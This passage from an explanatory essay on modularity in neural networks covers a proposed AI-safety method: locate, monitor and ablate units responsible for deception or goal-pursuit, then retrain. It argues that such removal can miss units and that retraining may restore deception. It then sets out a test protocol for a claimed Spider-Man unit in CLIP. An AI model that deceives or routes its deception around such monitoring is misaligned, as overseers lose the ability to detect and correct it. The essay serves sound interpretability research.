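If the four concepts vary equally and independently, the correlation between a and h is only 0.5, and the same is true of the other three units. Once the baseline is subtracted, the concept would fail the test, even though both models represent it perfectly. Counting the units that recur across networks therefore gives a lower bound on what the networks have in common. An interpreter who has found a unit in one model should expect to search again in the next, for directions as well as units.

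### Inspecting a network part by part

Some AI safety researchers hope that modularity will make large models easier to control. According to one version of the argument, neuroscientists learned a lot by finding which brain regions support which abilities, long before they understood how those regions work. If a trained network has similar modules, researchers might find the ones responsible for deception or for pursuing goals, watch their activity, and set their weights to zero. Further training could then restore any useful abilities the network lost. A more speculative suggestion is to train a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour forms a module that researchers can remove.

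In an online discussion of this argument, one reader objected to the comparison with brains because nearby neurons in a brain use fewer resources to communicate than distant ones, which encourages local modules, while distance has no such effect in a standard network. This is a good objection to expecting modules in the wiring, but it is less of a problem for functional modules, since Han and colleagues found partly separate units for language and reasoning in models where distance has no effect. Other readers doubted that the reported differences in n-cut were large enough to matter, and worried that random directions often look as meaningful as units. Another noted that researchers have full access to an artificial network's weights and gradients, so they need not study it as neuroscientists study brains. This weakens the analogy but helps the proposal, because that access makes the relevant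 experiments possible.

The bigger difficulty is that each step of the proposal relies on one of the inferences above. Failing to find a unit for deception would not show that a model cannot deceive. A unit that responds to stories about liars may play no part in the model's own lies. Even if removing some units stops the deception in tests, other units may still support it in situations the tests left out. The training meant to restore useful abilities could also restore deception. The proposal could still work for a function that depends on a few known units, but researchers would have to show this for each function and each model.

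### A protocol for "this is the Spider-Man module"

A claim about a module is easier to test if it specifies what should fail and what should survive when the module is removed. For unit 244, the claim could be that removing it lowers CLIP's accuracy on Spider-Man by at least 20 points and on any other subject by at most 2. These thresholds are arbitrary, but researchers should fix them before looking at the results. They should also test the unit on pictures they didn't use to choose it, as Bau and colleagues did.

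| Test | Procedure | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of activation | Label pictures from several collections at every level of activation, without seeing the levels | Most of the activity comes from something other than Spider-Man |
| Ablation on other tasks | Remove the unit and test spiders, the printed word "spider", other superheroes and unrelated subjects separately | Other subjects suffer about as much, or nothing does |
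| Untrained network | Run the same search on the same architecture with its starting weights | The search finds units that are just as selective |
| Other seeds | Train again with new random seeds, then look for a matching unit or direction | No match that passes the ablation test |
| Altered data | Train without Spider-Man, and separately without an equal number of random pictures | The unit still forms without Spider-Man, or also disappears in the control |

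The first three tests need no new training. Researchers could also remove each unit in the layer in turn to see how unusual unit 244 is. They should try replacing a unit's activation with both zero and its average, since Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage than zeros in their networks. If removing unit 244 alone has no effect, the next step is to remove it together with other Spider-Man units. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test on their scene classifier. When they removed the five most important units for a class, that class lost about 28% of its accuracy, and when they removed ten, it lost over 40%. Removing random units had almost no effect.

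The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose that removing unit 244 lowers accuracy by 30 points on Spider-Man, 27 on real spiders and 2 on Batman. Removing a Batman unit costs 24 points on Batman and 3 on Spider-Man, and removing a unit for real spiders costs 20 points on spiders and 5 on Spider-Man. On the double-dissociation index that Saha and colleagues used for recurrent networks, the comparison with Batman gives

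min(0.30, 0.24) − max(0.02, 0.03) = 0.21

while the comparison with spiders gives min(0.30, 0.20) − max(0.27, 0.05), which is negative and so counts as 0. A researcher who tested only superheroes would report a Spider-Man module, and one who also tested spiders would not.

The last two tests require training CLIP again, which is expensive, so researchers would have to use a smaller model. That model could also help explain how the unit links pictures with words. Researchers could keep every picture of Spider-Man but replace his name in the captions with "a man in a costume" and blot out the name wherever it appears in a picture. If a unit for the costume still formed but did not respond to his printed name, the link must have come from the text.

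The tests can disagree. If a unit passes the ablation test but has no counterpart in networks trained from other seeds, it is still a module, though only of that one network. A unit that appears under every seed is a reliable detector of Spider-Man but not a module if removing it impairs no particular ability.
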